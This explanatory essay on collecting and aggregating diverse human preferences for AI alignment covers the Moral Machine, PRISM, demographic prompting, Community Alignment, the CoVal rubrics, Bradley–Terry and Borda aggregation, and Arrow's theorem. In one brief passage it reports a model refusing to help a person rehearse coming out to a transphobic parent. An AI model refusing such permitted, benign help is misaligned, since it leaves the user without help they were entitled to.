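The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, as was the preference for sparing people of higher status. Southern players also had a much weaker preference for humans over pets. All three clusters gave similar weight to sparing people who were crossing legally, but players in poorer countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

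This sort of analysis will divide any set of countries into groups, so the clusters need independent support. Awad and colleagues point out that theirs broadly match an existing map of cultural values. The same clusters appeared among players who looked only at the pictures, which makes translation an unlikely explanation.

Personal characteristics mattered less. Nearly 493,000 players completed an optional survey, and splitting them by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion never reversed the direction of an average preference. For example, men also favoured sparing women, but less strongly than women did. Individuals may still have disagreed. With a 75–25 split, a quarter of the choices go against the majority, and those choices could come from a minority who consistently disagree or from occasional lapses by everyone. The game is poorly suited to telling these apart because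 the 2.3 million participants counted by Awad and colleagues made only about 17 decisions each on average, little more than one session of 13 scenarios.

A common objection to the study is that its players chose to take part in an online game, so they may differ from their neighbours. The huge number of decisions makes the random error tiny but doesn't reduce this bias. Awad and colleagues reply that the results follow known cultural and economic differences. For instance, the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its players' choices tended to differ from those of American players (a correlation of 0.49). This is good evidence that the game measured real differences between countries. It is weaker evidence of how strong any preference is within a country, because a similar bias among players everywhere could shift all the estimates in the same direction.

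Critics also object that the dilemmas are artificial, since cars rarely have to choose whom to kill. Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how rare such cases are, because drivers who face one may die or not notice it. They add that society needs to agree on rules in advance even if the cases are rare, and that cars will more often have to distribute risks than choose who dies. This answers the objection about rarity, but the dilemmas are also artificial because players knew exactly who would die, and sometimes the victims' jobs. A real car would have only probabilities, and people who would sacrifice an elderly pedestrian in the game may not accept a small extra risk to all elderly pedestrians.

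### PRISM and the choice of participants

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected much more information about far fewer people. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the survey platform Prolific, including census-matched samples from the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants filled in a questionnaire about themselves and what they wanted from AI, then rated the responses of 21 language models in 8,011 conversations. A pseudonymous identifier links each person's ratings to their questionnaire answers.

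Researchers asked each participant to have six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The site recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number to the participant. The participant then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The researchers instructed the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, so that length would influence the ratings less.

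The ranking of the models depended on who took part. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. The ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in the unrestricted ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. These models are out of date, but the same problem would affect a ranking of newer ones.

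Some of the regional changes may be due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the order of the top ten models was very uncertain. The participants also wrote their own questions, so a model might do badly in one region because people there asked about subjects it handled poorly. But differences remained when people asked the same thing, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists.

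Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. They drew panels from the census-matched samples, assigned each panel the model it rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited other people. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a worse model. In the American sample, all-male panels tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well. All-white panels did slightly better than representative ones for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white.

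Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of getting a participant's highest rating when it appeared alongside three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement could be noise, because rating an answer on a slider is demanding and people use the scale differently. It is hard to tell from PRISM how much is noise, because participants rated answers to their own questions, so two people seldom judged the same text.

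### What people mean by truthfulness

PRISM's questionnaire also asked participants to describe, in two to five sentences, how they would instruct an AI system to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the 1,500 replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by kindness and support, at 23%.

Most people who asked for truthfulness used a word such as "factual" or "accurate" without explaining it. Those who did explain wanted different things. Some asked for every side of a question so they could make up their own minds. Others wanted reliable sources, preferably a consensus of experts, and a smaller group stressed scientific methods such as peer review. Some wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect.

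These definitions can require different answers to the same question. If a user asks whether Covid vaccines are safe, an answer that reports the medical consensus would satisfy someone who trusts experts but seem one-sided to someone who wants each worldview to have equal weight. In one PRISM conversation that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked, a participant asked about this subject and regarded the factually correct replies as propaganda. A reward model that learns only that people prefer "truthful" answers cannot satisfy both kinds of user.

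Participants disagreed about other requests. About 15% discussed whether AI should seem human, and of these 57% were in favour, 33% were against and 10% had mixed feelings. About 11% mentioned restrictions on what AI will discuss, with 65% of them in favour and 23% against. Many participants also attached conditions to their requests, such as that a system should never sound human unless the user asks. A single choice between two answers doesn't record that condition, though a reward model could learn it if the data included enough examples where the user asks and enough where they don't.

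The percentages show how many participants mentioned a quality, not how many wanted it. The replies averaged 40 words, and people often leave out what they take for granted. When PRISM participants were asked directly how important certain qualities were, their average ratings for factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were all between 86 and 89 out of 100. Many of the 51% who didn't mention truthfulness therefore probably want it too. Participants disagreed far more about whether an AI system should reflect their own values. Their ratings for that averaged 54 and were widely spread.

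The figures also depend on who coded the replies. One researcher coded all of them and another independently coded 10%. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think the coders had stable but different interpretations of categories such as helpfulness, which would make this another case of disagreement over an ambiguous item.

Of 50 conversations checked for factual accuracy, 12 contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the participant chose the answer with the most mistakes. By contrast, a participant who was an expert on Italian comics kept testing a model until it invented something. Both kinds of rater may value truthfulness equally, but only the expert's choices would train a model to be accurate about comics.

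### How well do demographics predict a person's judgement?

In the same analysis, men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for kindness and support. If half the participants were men, roughly 17% of men and 29% of the others would have asked. The difference is large enough to interest a researcher, but it hardly helps to predict what one person wants, because most people in both groups didn't ask.

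Combining several characteristics may work better. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) used characteristics including education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality to predict whether particular raters would call a text hateful or toxic. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of positive predictions that were right with the share of positive cases the model found.

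| What the model used | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| The text, after training on majority labels | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| The text, with a separate output for each rater | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| The text and a simple list of the rater's characteristics | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| The text and characteristics, with their new training method | 0.725 | 0.645 |

With the best method, when the model predicted that a rater would call a text hateful, it was right about 73% of the time, and it caught about 73% of the texts that raters did call hateful. The poor result for majority labels shows how much a developer can lose by storing only the winning vote. Some training methods keep the individual votes for this reason.

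These results don't show that demographics cause the judgements, or that the model could predict those of new raters. Zhang and Çöltekin kept the training and test texts separate, but mostly the same raters judged both. The hate speech data include seven characteristics for about 2,300 raters, so only a few people may share the same combination of all seven. The model could then partly use that combination to identify individuals and learn how they tend to judge texts. The separate-output model is also a weak comparison, because many raters had supplied 20 or fewer training labels. A fairer test would use raters whose judgements were left out of training entirely.

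Developers often tell a language model to answer as a member of a particular group, which is cheaper than training it on that group's judgements. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available characteristics on five tasks, using five small open models. It measured the models' agreement with the human labels using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

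The results were mostly modest. On toxicity, Mistral 7B's score rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt included the rater's LGBTQ status and politics. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no demographic information, and adding race lowered one Llama model's score from 0.349 to 0.252. Agreement usually peaked with one to three characteristics and fell when the prompt listed them all. The peak scores may be slightly inflated, because the toxicity task had 255 possible combinations of characteristics and the best of so many scores will partly reflect luck.

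Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked which groups benefit from such prompts. They had 23 open models rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text was on a five-point scale. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the five ratings with the ratings from real members of each group, 971 people in total.

Without a demographic profile, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of white, college-educated raters. For models trained to follow instructions, adding a profile made little difference on average, but it improved the match with some groups and worsened it with others. Telling these models to judge offensiveness as a Black person reduced their match with Black raters by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one step in the wrong direction on the five-point rating scale. For Black women,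 the match fell by 0.087.

The models seem to have relied on stereotypes. Women in the data found the texts about as offensive as the average rater did, but telling a model to answer as a woman raised its ratings. Black raters gave ratings 0.052 higher than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but giving the models a Black rater's profile raised their ratings by 0.080. Larger models were no better at adopting a profile. Models without instruction training improved with profiles for every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suggest this training may be responsible.

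The study by Occhipinti and colleagues covers three tasks in English, and each text had only about six ratings, so the figures for any one text and group come from very few people. The results are still compatible with Zhang and Çöltekin's, because their model was trained on thousands of judgements by the people whose ratings it predicted, whereas a prompted model has to infer what a demographic label implies. Occhipinti and colleagues also cite research in which a rater's own past judgements or stated values predicted their ratings better than demographics did.

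### Simulated members of absent groups

The evidence so far is against using language models to stand in for people missing from a developer's pool of raters, such as older people in rural Kenya. The evidence is especially unfavourable for minority groups, whose judgements the models in Occhipinti and colleagues' study reproduced less well when they had a profile than when they didn't.

The developer would also have no good way to check the simulation. Showing that it matches the absent group requires judgements from real members of that group, preferably on similar questions, and if the developer collected those, the group would no longer be absent. Simulating more people doesn't solve the problem, because they would all share the model's mistakes. Ten thousand simulated older Kenyans would give a very precise estimate of the model's average answer, but that answer could still be wrong about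 real older Kenyans. Survey researchers can give extra weight to the answers of a few real members of a small group, but they can't do this if the survey includes none.

PRISM has a milder version of this gap. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that its African participants all come from one country, so even its real raters can't represent Africa. Later datasets such as Community Alignment also recruited in several countries, but no dataset of this kind covers everyone who uses a chatbot.

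Simulating raters is easier to defend when real people have already supplied some of the data. A developer could predict how existing raters would judge new answers, and test the method by hiding some of their real judgements and measuring how often it predicts them correctly for each group. Simulated participants could also help find confusing questions before a survey begins, since nobody would treat their answers as evidence of what people want.

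Real participants can also raise problems that the researchers hadn't thought to ask about. One person in PRISM described their frustration when a model refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. The refusal may have been meant to protect people like them. A developer simulating this person with a model would have had to know about the problem already, or hope that the model would generate it.

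## How does the design of the question shape the preferences that are found?

Even when a developer recruits the right people, a comparison can reveal their preference only if the answers differ in the relevant way. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, a religious rater still has to choose among them. The developer then learns which secular answer the rater liked best, but not whether they would have preferred a religious one.

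More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose a rater's score for an answer is:

score = a × (how religious the answer is) + b × (how clear it is)

If two answers are equally secular, the secularity terms cancel in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the gap between the scores depends only on clarity. A devout rater and an atheist who care equally about clarity would therefore tend to vote the same way, however many such pairs they judged.

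Missing options do more damage if the developer forgets that they were missing. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who picks an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging. A robot wrongly assumes that the shopper could also see a cheap, dull packet with more peanuts, so it may conclude that the shopper cares about packaging. In the worst case, such a mistake leads an observer to update strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants. A developer would make a similar mistake by concluding that people prefer secular comfort when all the candidate responses were secular.

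Recording every option offered alongside each choice makes this mistake easier to avoid. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) does this for 44,226 decisions by 8,167 people in six interactive story games. But even a complete record can't show whether people would have chosen an option they weren't offered.

### What 15,000 people chose and 21 models wrote

To see whether this problem affects everyday chatbot use, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples by age, gender, education and region. The 60 prompts included requests for help talking to the user's mother, an explanation of who the Normans were, and a funny wedding toast for a groom the user used to date. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose one of four short answers to each.

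Most of the prompts (70%) tested one of two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as autonomy, tolerance and taking part in decisions.

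The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to write the answers. For each prompt, they selected one answer from each end of a dimension and a balanced one, then added the model's default answer. Participants received 1 point for choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one, and 0 for a traditional or survival one. A participant's preference score on each dimension was the average of these points.

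Most scores were near the middle, but every country had a substantial number of people in each of the four corners. The countries looked much alike, unlike in the Moral Machine's results. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because their prompts were everyday and non-political, while the World Values Survey includes questions about subjects such as God and abortion. For everyday, non-political requests, a developer could infer little from someone's country about which values that person prefers in an answer.

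The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, 20 times each. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational or self-expressive than the balanced answer from the survey. In English, nearly all the models favoured both secular-rational and self-expression values, a sameness that Zhang and colleagues call an "algorithmic monoculture". The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

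### How to read the 41% figure

In the paper's best-known result, the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. To calculate this, the researchers took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If the lowest model scores were 0.55 and 0.60, someone with scores of 0.70 and 0.65 would match, but someone with 0.90 and 0.50 would not. A person with 1.0 on both dimensions would also match, even if every model was much more moderate, so the 41% is the share of people whose scores fall in roughly the same region as the models' scores.

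Zhang and colleagues excluded choices of Llama's default answer from the main analysis, so the scores describe what people chose when they didn't choose the default. Their reason was sensible, because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave those values two of the four places. But American participants chose the default 61% of the time, although it was only one of four answers, and participants chose it 53% of the time in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. With these choices included, scores shifted towards self-expression but remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational values, and a sizeable minority in every country still leaned towards survival values.

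Excluding the default also leaves few choices per person. An American participant would have judged about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven for each if evenly divided. Removing 61% of those choices leaves fewer than three per dimension. With so few choices, even people who chose at random would get widely varying scores. If everyone made three random choices per dimension and the lowest model score was 0.5 on both, about 40% of people would count as matches, which is very close to the published figure.

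We can't tell from the 41% how much of the variation comes from lasting differences in values, though this doesn't mean the participants were guessing. Asking the same people again would help. Some better evidence comes from an earlier exploratory study, in which about 200 people from each country wrote their own ideal answers to several prompts instead of choosing from the researchers' options. The same two dimensions stood out in that study.

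The result also depends on GPT-4o as a judge. On answers the researchers had labelled by hand, it was right 80–84% of the time about traditional and secular-rational values, and 88–91% about survival and self-expression values. Random errors wouldn't put 21 models in the same corner, but a consistent bias could contribute. For example, the models could answer at length, while the balanced answers were only two or three sentences long, and the judge may have treated extra detail as a sign of certain values.

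Zhang and colleagues chose two broad dimensions because a dataset that can't reveal differences even on these probably misses subtler ones too. They don't claim that the two dimensions capture everything people care about. Their argument depends only on the finding that models seldom write traditional or survival answers unprompted, not on the exact figure of 41%.

### Generating answers that differ

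Developers usually create a set of candidate answers by giving one or more models the same prompt several times. The models choose words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the answers differ in wording but often express the same values. When GPT-4o received the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, every answer began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

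On average across the models, a set of four such answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival one 30% of the time. If a model has probability p of writing a traditional answer on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one in four = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

A result of 15% means that p, the chance that any one answer is traditional, is about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one, which is far too many for a rater to compare. Raising the temperature doesn't reliably help, because the answers can vary more in wording without varying more in the values they express.

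Zhang and colleagues instead ask one model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. With this instruction, GPT-4o gave the procrastinating user four quite different answers. One welcomed the chat as human connection, another suggested spending five minutes on the task first, and a third said that life isn't all about productivity.

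The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to only 53%. The instruction mentioned neither kind of value, so the models evidently could write such answers but usually didn't. GPT-4o again judged which answers counted, so these figures don't show that people with traditional values would recognise the answers as their own. A model might well write a stereotype of a traditional answer, as other models exaggerated group differences when researchers told them to answer as a particular kind of person.

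### Can a model learn from these candidate sets?

To test whether the new candidate sets improve training, Zhang and colleagues prepared three versions of the data using the opening prompts from PRISM. The first kept PRISM's original answers, the second used four answers generated independently by Llama 3.3 70B, and the third used four answers that Llama generated together.

PRISM's participants had never seen most of these answers, so GPT-4o chose the "preferred" one in all three versions. In each run, it picked the answer that best expressed a given value, such as traditional values. The researchers then trained models on the choices by several methods and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of the untrained model. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference. These are the results for DPO (after an initial round of imitation training) on Llama 3.1 8B:

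| Value to learn | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's original answers from 21 models | Answers written together by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

This is probably because the judge has little basis for choosing among four answers that express the same values. The researchers broke ties at random, and training on random choices doesn't push a model in any direction. Using 21 models instead of one helped only a little because the models tended to answer in similar ways.

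The improvement also extended to secular-rational and self-expression values, even though ordinary candidate sets already contain many answers that express them. Having many secular answers in a set doesn't make it easier to learn that someone prefers them, because the person has few traditional answers to reject.

Answers written together weren't better in every test. The simplest method, which shows a model ten earlier choices in its prompt instead of training it, gave Llama 3.1 8B a win rate for survival values of 42.8% with the answers written together and 49.4% with PRISM's original answers. With fine-tuning, the answers written together always did better, but the gains for secular-rational values were sometimes only about 5 percentage points.

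Using the same judge to label the data and score the results suits this experiment, despite the apparent circularity, because it tests whether a model can learn a known preference from a given set of answers. GPT-4o's preference was known because the researchers had specified it, so inconsistent or careless human raters couldn't have caused a model's failure to learn from PRISM's original answers. The experiment doesn't show that real users would like the trained models better. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their positive result is weaker than their negative one, because they tested the method on only two dimensions of value. An instruction to vary values might do little to reveal tastes in humour or detail.

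### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. In the first exchange of each conversation, raters saw three answers that Llama 3.3 70B had written together and one default answer. In later exchanges, the model wrote all four together. Raters started with the researchers' prompts and then wrote their own. The instructions told them to rely on personal opinion and ignore what the company might value, whereas InstructGPT's raters had followed OpenAI's criteria.

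Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median rater made 67 comparisons, and 2,582 of the prompts have judgements from at least ten people each. Researchers can therefore study how people disagree about the same set of answers, which is rarely possible with PRISM. Raters explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons.

The choice of prompts still limits what the data can show. The researchers told the model that drafted the supplied prompts to avoid politics, health and several other sensitive subjects, so people's views on those appear only if raters raised them. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the answers. If it never gives a certain kind of answer, even when asked for variety, the data can't show who would have wanted it.

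Candidate sets also affect what later researchers find in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found almost no preference for agreeable answers in Community Alignment, but in about 70% of its comparisons the answers were equally agreeable, so such a preference couldn't have affected the choice. Leaving out these comparisons raises the gap between how often raters chose the more and the less agreeable answer from 1.5 to about 5 percentage points, compared with 17.5 in HH-RLHF. The datasets still differ, but the gap in Community Alignment is tiny partly because raters could seldom express the preference.

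### Asking people for their criteria

Varied answers help reveal what people choose, but a developer still has to guess why. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which people gave reasons as well as rankings, so that the company could compare their views with its rules for its models. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

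Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 invented prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the right answer. For each prompt, OpenAI generated three answers that covered different realistic opinions and added one from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four answers and explained their choices. They also rated criteria for a good answer and could write their own.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon et al., 2026) turned the criteria into a public dataset. Participants had rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt on a scale from −10 to 10. A positive rating means that an answer should do what the criterion describes, a negative rating means that it should avoid it, and the size of the rating shows how much the participant cares. After the researchers used language models to help remove vague, contradictory and irrelevant criteria, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

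This format makes people less dependent on the four candidates, because they can ask for something that none of the answers contains. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one participant wanted the answer to briefly explain how the idea arose, and another wanted it to consider an income that would prevent starvation but not pay every bill. A ranking alone could record such a wish only if one of the answers satisfied it.

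Hitzig and colleagues warn that the ready-made criteria may anchor participants' responses or miss concerns that matter for a particular prompt. Participants also never saw one another's criteria, so nobody knows how many others would have agreed with a good suggestion. They judged each answer in isolation, too. OpenAI notes that someone might rate an answer to a request for erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance, which matter when a company sets a rule for millions of conversations.

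### The full and core rubrics

CoVal comes in two versions. The full rubrics keep all the usable criteria, about 15 per prompt, including ones that conflict. To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues add up the contributions of the criteria it satisfies:

contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^¼

They then divide the total by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives only slightly more weight to criteria that more people rated. If 16 people give one criterion an average rating of +6, it contributes 6 × 2 = 12 points. If one person writes another criterion and rates it +10, it contributes 10 points, nearly as much. If 16 people give a third criterion an average of −4, an answer that satisfies it loses 8 points. The highest achievable score is 22, so an answer that satisfies only the first criterion scores 12/22, or 0.55. One that satisfies the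 first and third scores 4/22, or 0.18.

Averaging the ratings hides some of the disagreement that the full rubrics preserve. If half the raters give a criterion +8 and the other half −8, the average is zero and the criterion has no effect on the score, just as if nobody cared about it. A developer can tell these cases apart only by looking at the individual ratings.

The core rubrics contain up to four criteria per prompt. A language model, with human review, rewrites the criteria as positive instructions, merges redundant ones, and selects highly rated ones that are compatible. Limiting the criteria this way makes the rubric easier to use, since an answer that satisfied 15 criteria might be far too long, and some sets of 15 are impossible to satisfy. An answer's score is the share of the selected criteria that it satisfies.

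The core version leaves out minority views and much of the conflict. In one prompt, a manager says that women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to legally avoid hiring them. The full rubric has positive ratings both for stating a clear moral objection and for keeping a neutral tone that doesn't scold the user. The core rubric contains neither. Under it, the model should warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders and avoid encouraging men-only advertising. A developer who uses only the core rubric wouldn't know that participants had asked for different tones.

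Even the remaining criteria may conflict with each other. Another prompt comes from a parent who wants help talking to their child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core rubric, the answer should have a neutral tone and no personal opinions, but it should also affirm same-sex relationships as morally equal to heterosexual ones. The second criterion may contradict the beliefs the parent wants to discuss. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core rubrics often reflect the dominant views among their participants.

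Written criteria let anyone see and challenge these choices. On the parent's prompt, the reasoning version of GPT-5 satisfied all four criteria, while the chat version missed the two that called for an expression of unconditional love and a set of conversation starters with a sample script. Someone who thinks a model shouldn't tell parents to express unconditional love can remove that criterion and score the answers again. A conventional reward model produces a score without such a list of reasons.

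### How well do the rubrics predict people's choices?

Hitzig and colleagues tested the rubrics on 140 of the prompts with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. Each participant ranked three answers to a prompt: the crowd's favourite from the first study, a version rewritten to satisfy more of the full rubric, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This was true for both rubrics and both groups, so the criteria had some predictive value for people who hadn't helped write them.

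The researchers also averaged everyone's rankings into one crowd ranking for each prompt. The full rubric put pairs of answers in the same order as the crowd 75% of the time, and the core rubric 76% of the time.

Predicting the crowd is easier than predicting an individual because averaging removes much of the variation between people. Suppose that on each pair, 70% of people agree with the crowd's order. A rubric that matches the crowd on 75% of pairs would predict 60% of individual choices (0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30), and even one that always matched the crowd would predict only 70%. The concordance of about 75% is therefore compatible with frequent disagreement between individuals, and it measures how well the rubrics recover the collective ranking rather than how well they serve each person.

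On the original four answers, concordance with the crowd was only 0.61 for the full rubrics and 0.58 for the core ones, even though the same participants had written and rated the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues say the two studies are hard to compare because they used different sets of answers. The original answers had a wider range of scores, which should have made them easier to rank, since the rubrics predict choices better when scores are further apart. Concordance may have been lower because the original crowd rankings were noisier. The original study had about 17 participants per prompt, whereas the new participants alone would have supplied about 42 rankings per prompt if each ranked the answers to 20 prompts.

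The candidate set also limits what this test can show. All three answers were derived from the one the crowd had ranked highest, so people who had favoured a very different answer couldn't choose it again. The full and core rubrics ordered about 90% of the pairs the same way, which Hitzig and colleagues take as a sign that the core version preserves most of the useful information. That may be true for variations on a popular answer, but the criteria it discards would matter most when people choose between answers that a minority loves and the majority dislikes.

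## How can conflicting judgements be combined?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for feedback on a short story they wrote. Answer A is a blunt critique, answer B makes the same points gently, and answer C is B with one paragraph repeated. Among the raters, 55% like bluntness and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 45% rank them B, C, A.

A beats each of the others by 55 to 45, but if raters compare all three pairs equally often, a reward model that fits the Bradley–Terry formula to their choices will put B first. The fitted scores below are relative to A.

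| Answer | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Sum | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 | −0.99 |

Training settles on the scores at which each answer's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual win rates. The scores therefore rank the answers in the order of these totals, and B comes first because every rater preferred it to C. The fitted model predicts that B will beat A in 63% of comparisons, although only 45% of raters preferred B to A.

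If the developer leaves C out, A wins, even though no rater has changed their mind about A or B and nobody liked C best. If the developer keeps C but adds a slightly worse copy of A, A wins again, with a sum of 2.10 to B's 1.90. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that near-copies are a particular problem for language models because sampling produces many paraphrases of the same answer. The number of paraphrases depends on how the developer sampled and filtered them as well as on what people want. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that DPO has the same weakness.

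Routine data cleaning can also change which answer wins. Many developers discard the minority votes on each pair as noise. The reward model then ranks answers by how many comparisons they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. A wins both of its comparisons, so it ranks first. The same ratings can therefore produce a blunt chatbot or a gentle one, depending on whether the developer keeps the minority votes.

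Preference tuning then magnifies the result. If a model was equally likely to give either answer before tuning, DPO with a β of 0.1 and B's lead of 0.53 would make it give B about 200 times as often as A, even though raters were almost evenly divided.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

The reward model's input in this example includes the answers but not the raters' taste for bluntness. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context. Hidden context includes anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the day or the rater's instructions.

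They proved that, when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to one of the alternatives. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the 18th century. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, so it is much older than RLHF. The new point was that developers had, in effect, been using a voting rule they hadn't chosen.

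Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose this information is worth −1 to the 80% of users who find it a small nuisance, and 10 to the other 20%. Its average value is 1.2 (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), so including it does more good than harm. But 80% of the comparisons favour responses without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

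A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The Borda count matches the average in some cases, such as when people's opinions vary in the same way for every answer. When opinions vary much more about some answers than others, the Borda count tends to give too little weight to strong feelings.

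That isn't always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as a rule that favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that a narrow majority loves. Its critics say this leads to blandness. In the short-story example, the Borda count gives the blunt majority their second choice and spares the gentle minority their last choice, which many people would consider a fair compromise. But it does so only because C contains a repeated paragraph.

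### What social choice theory adds

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups can turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that AI developers should use it deliberately. They give an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank the options A, B, C, four rank them A, C, B, nine rank them B, C, A, four rank them C, A, B, and two rank them C, B, A. Three well-known rules produce three different winners:

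| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Each first place earns 2 points and each second place earns 1 | C wins with 25 points, ahead of B (24) and A (20) |
| Instant runoff | The option with the fewest first places drops out, and its votes go to the voters' next choices | C drops out, then A beats B by 12 to 11 |
| Ranked pairs | Majority verdicts count in order of their margins, except any that would contradict stronger ones | B wins, ahead of C and A |

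Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whichever option wins, most voters would have preferred one of the others. This outcome does not result from an error in any of these rules.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty is general. He wanted a rule that would turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. If everyone preferred one option to another, the group should too. The group's ordering of two options should depend only on how people order those two. When there are at least three options, the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always prevails.

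Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a group has to relax the last demand, which the Bradley–Terry fit violates when its ranking of A and B depends on C. Numerical ratings offer one way around Arrow's theorem, because a developer can average them. But averaging assumes that one person's 7 out of 10 means the same as another's, which the data cannot confirm.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tested RLHF against two milder requirements. Pareto optimality requires the reward model to prefer one answer to another whenever every rater does. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model is able to produce it. RLHF fails the second requirement in the short-story example, where the ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority but the fitted scores give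 B, A, C.

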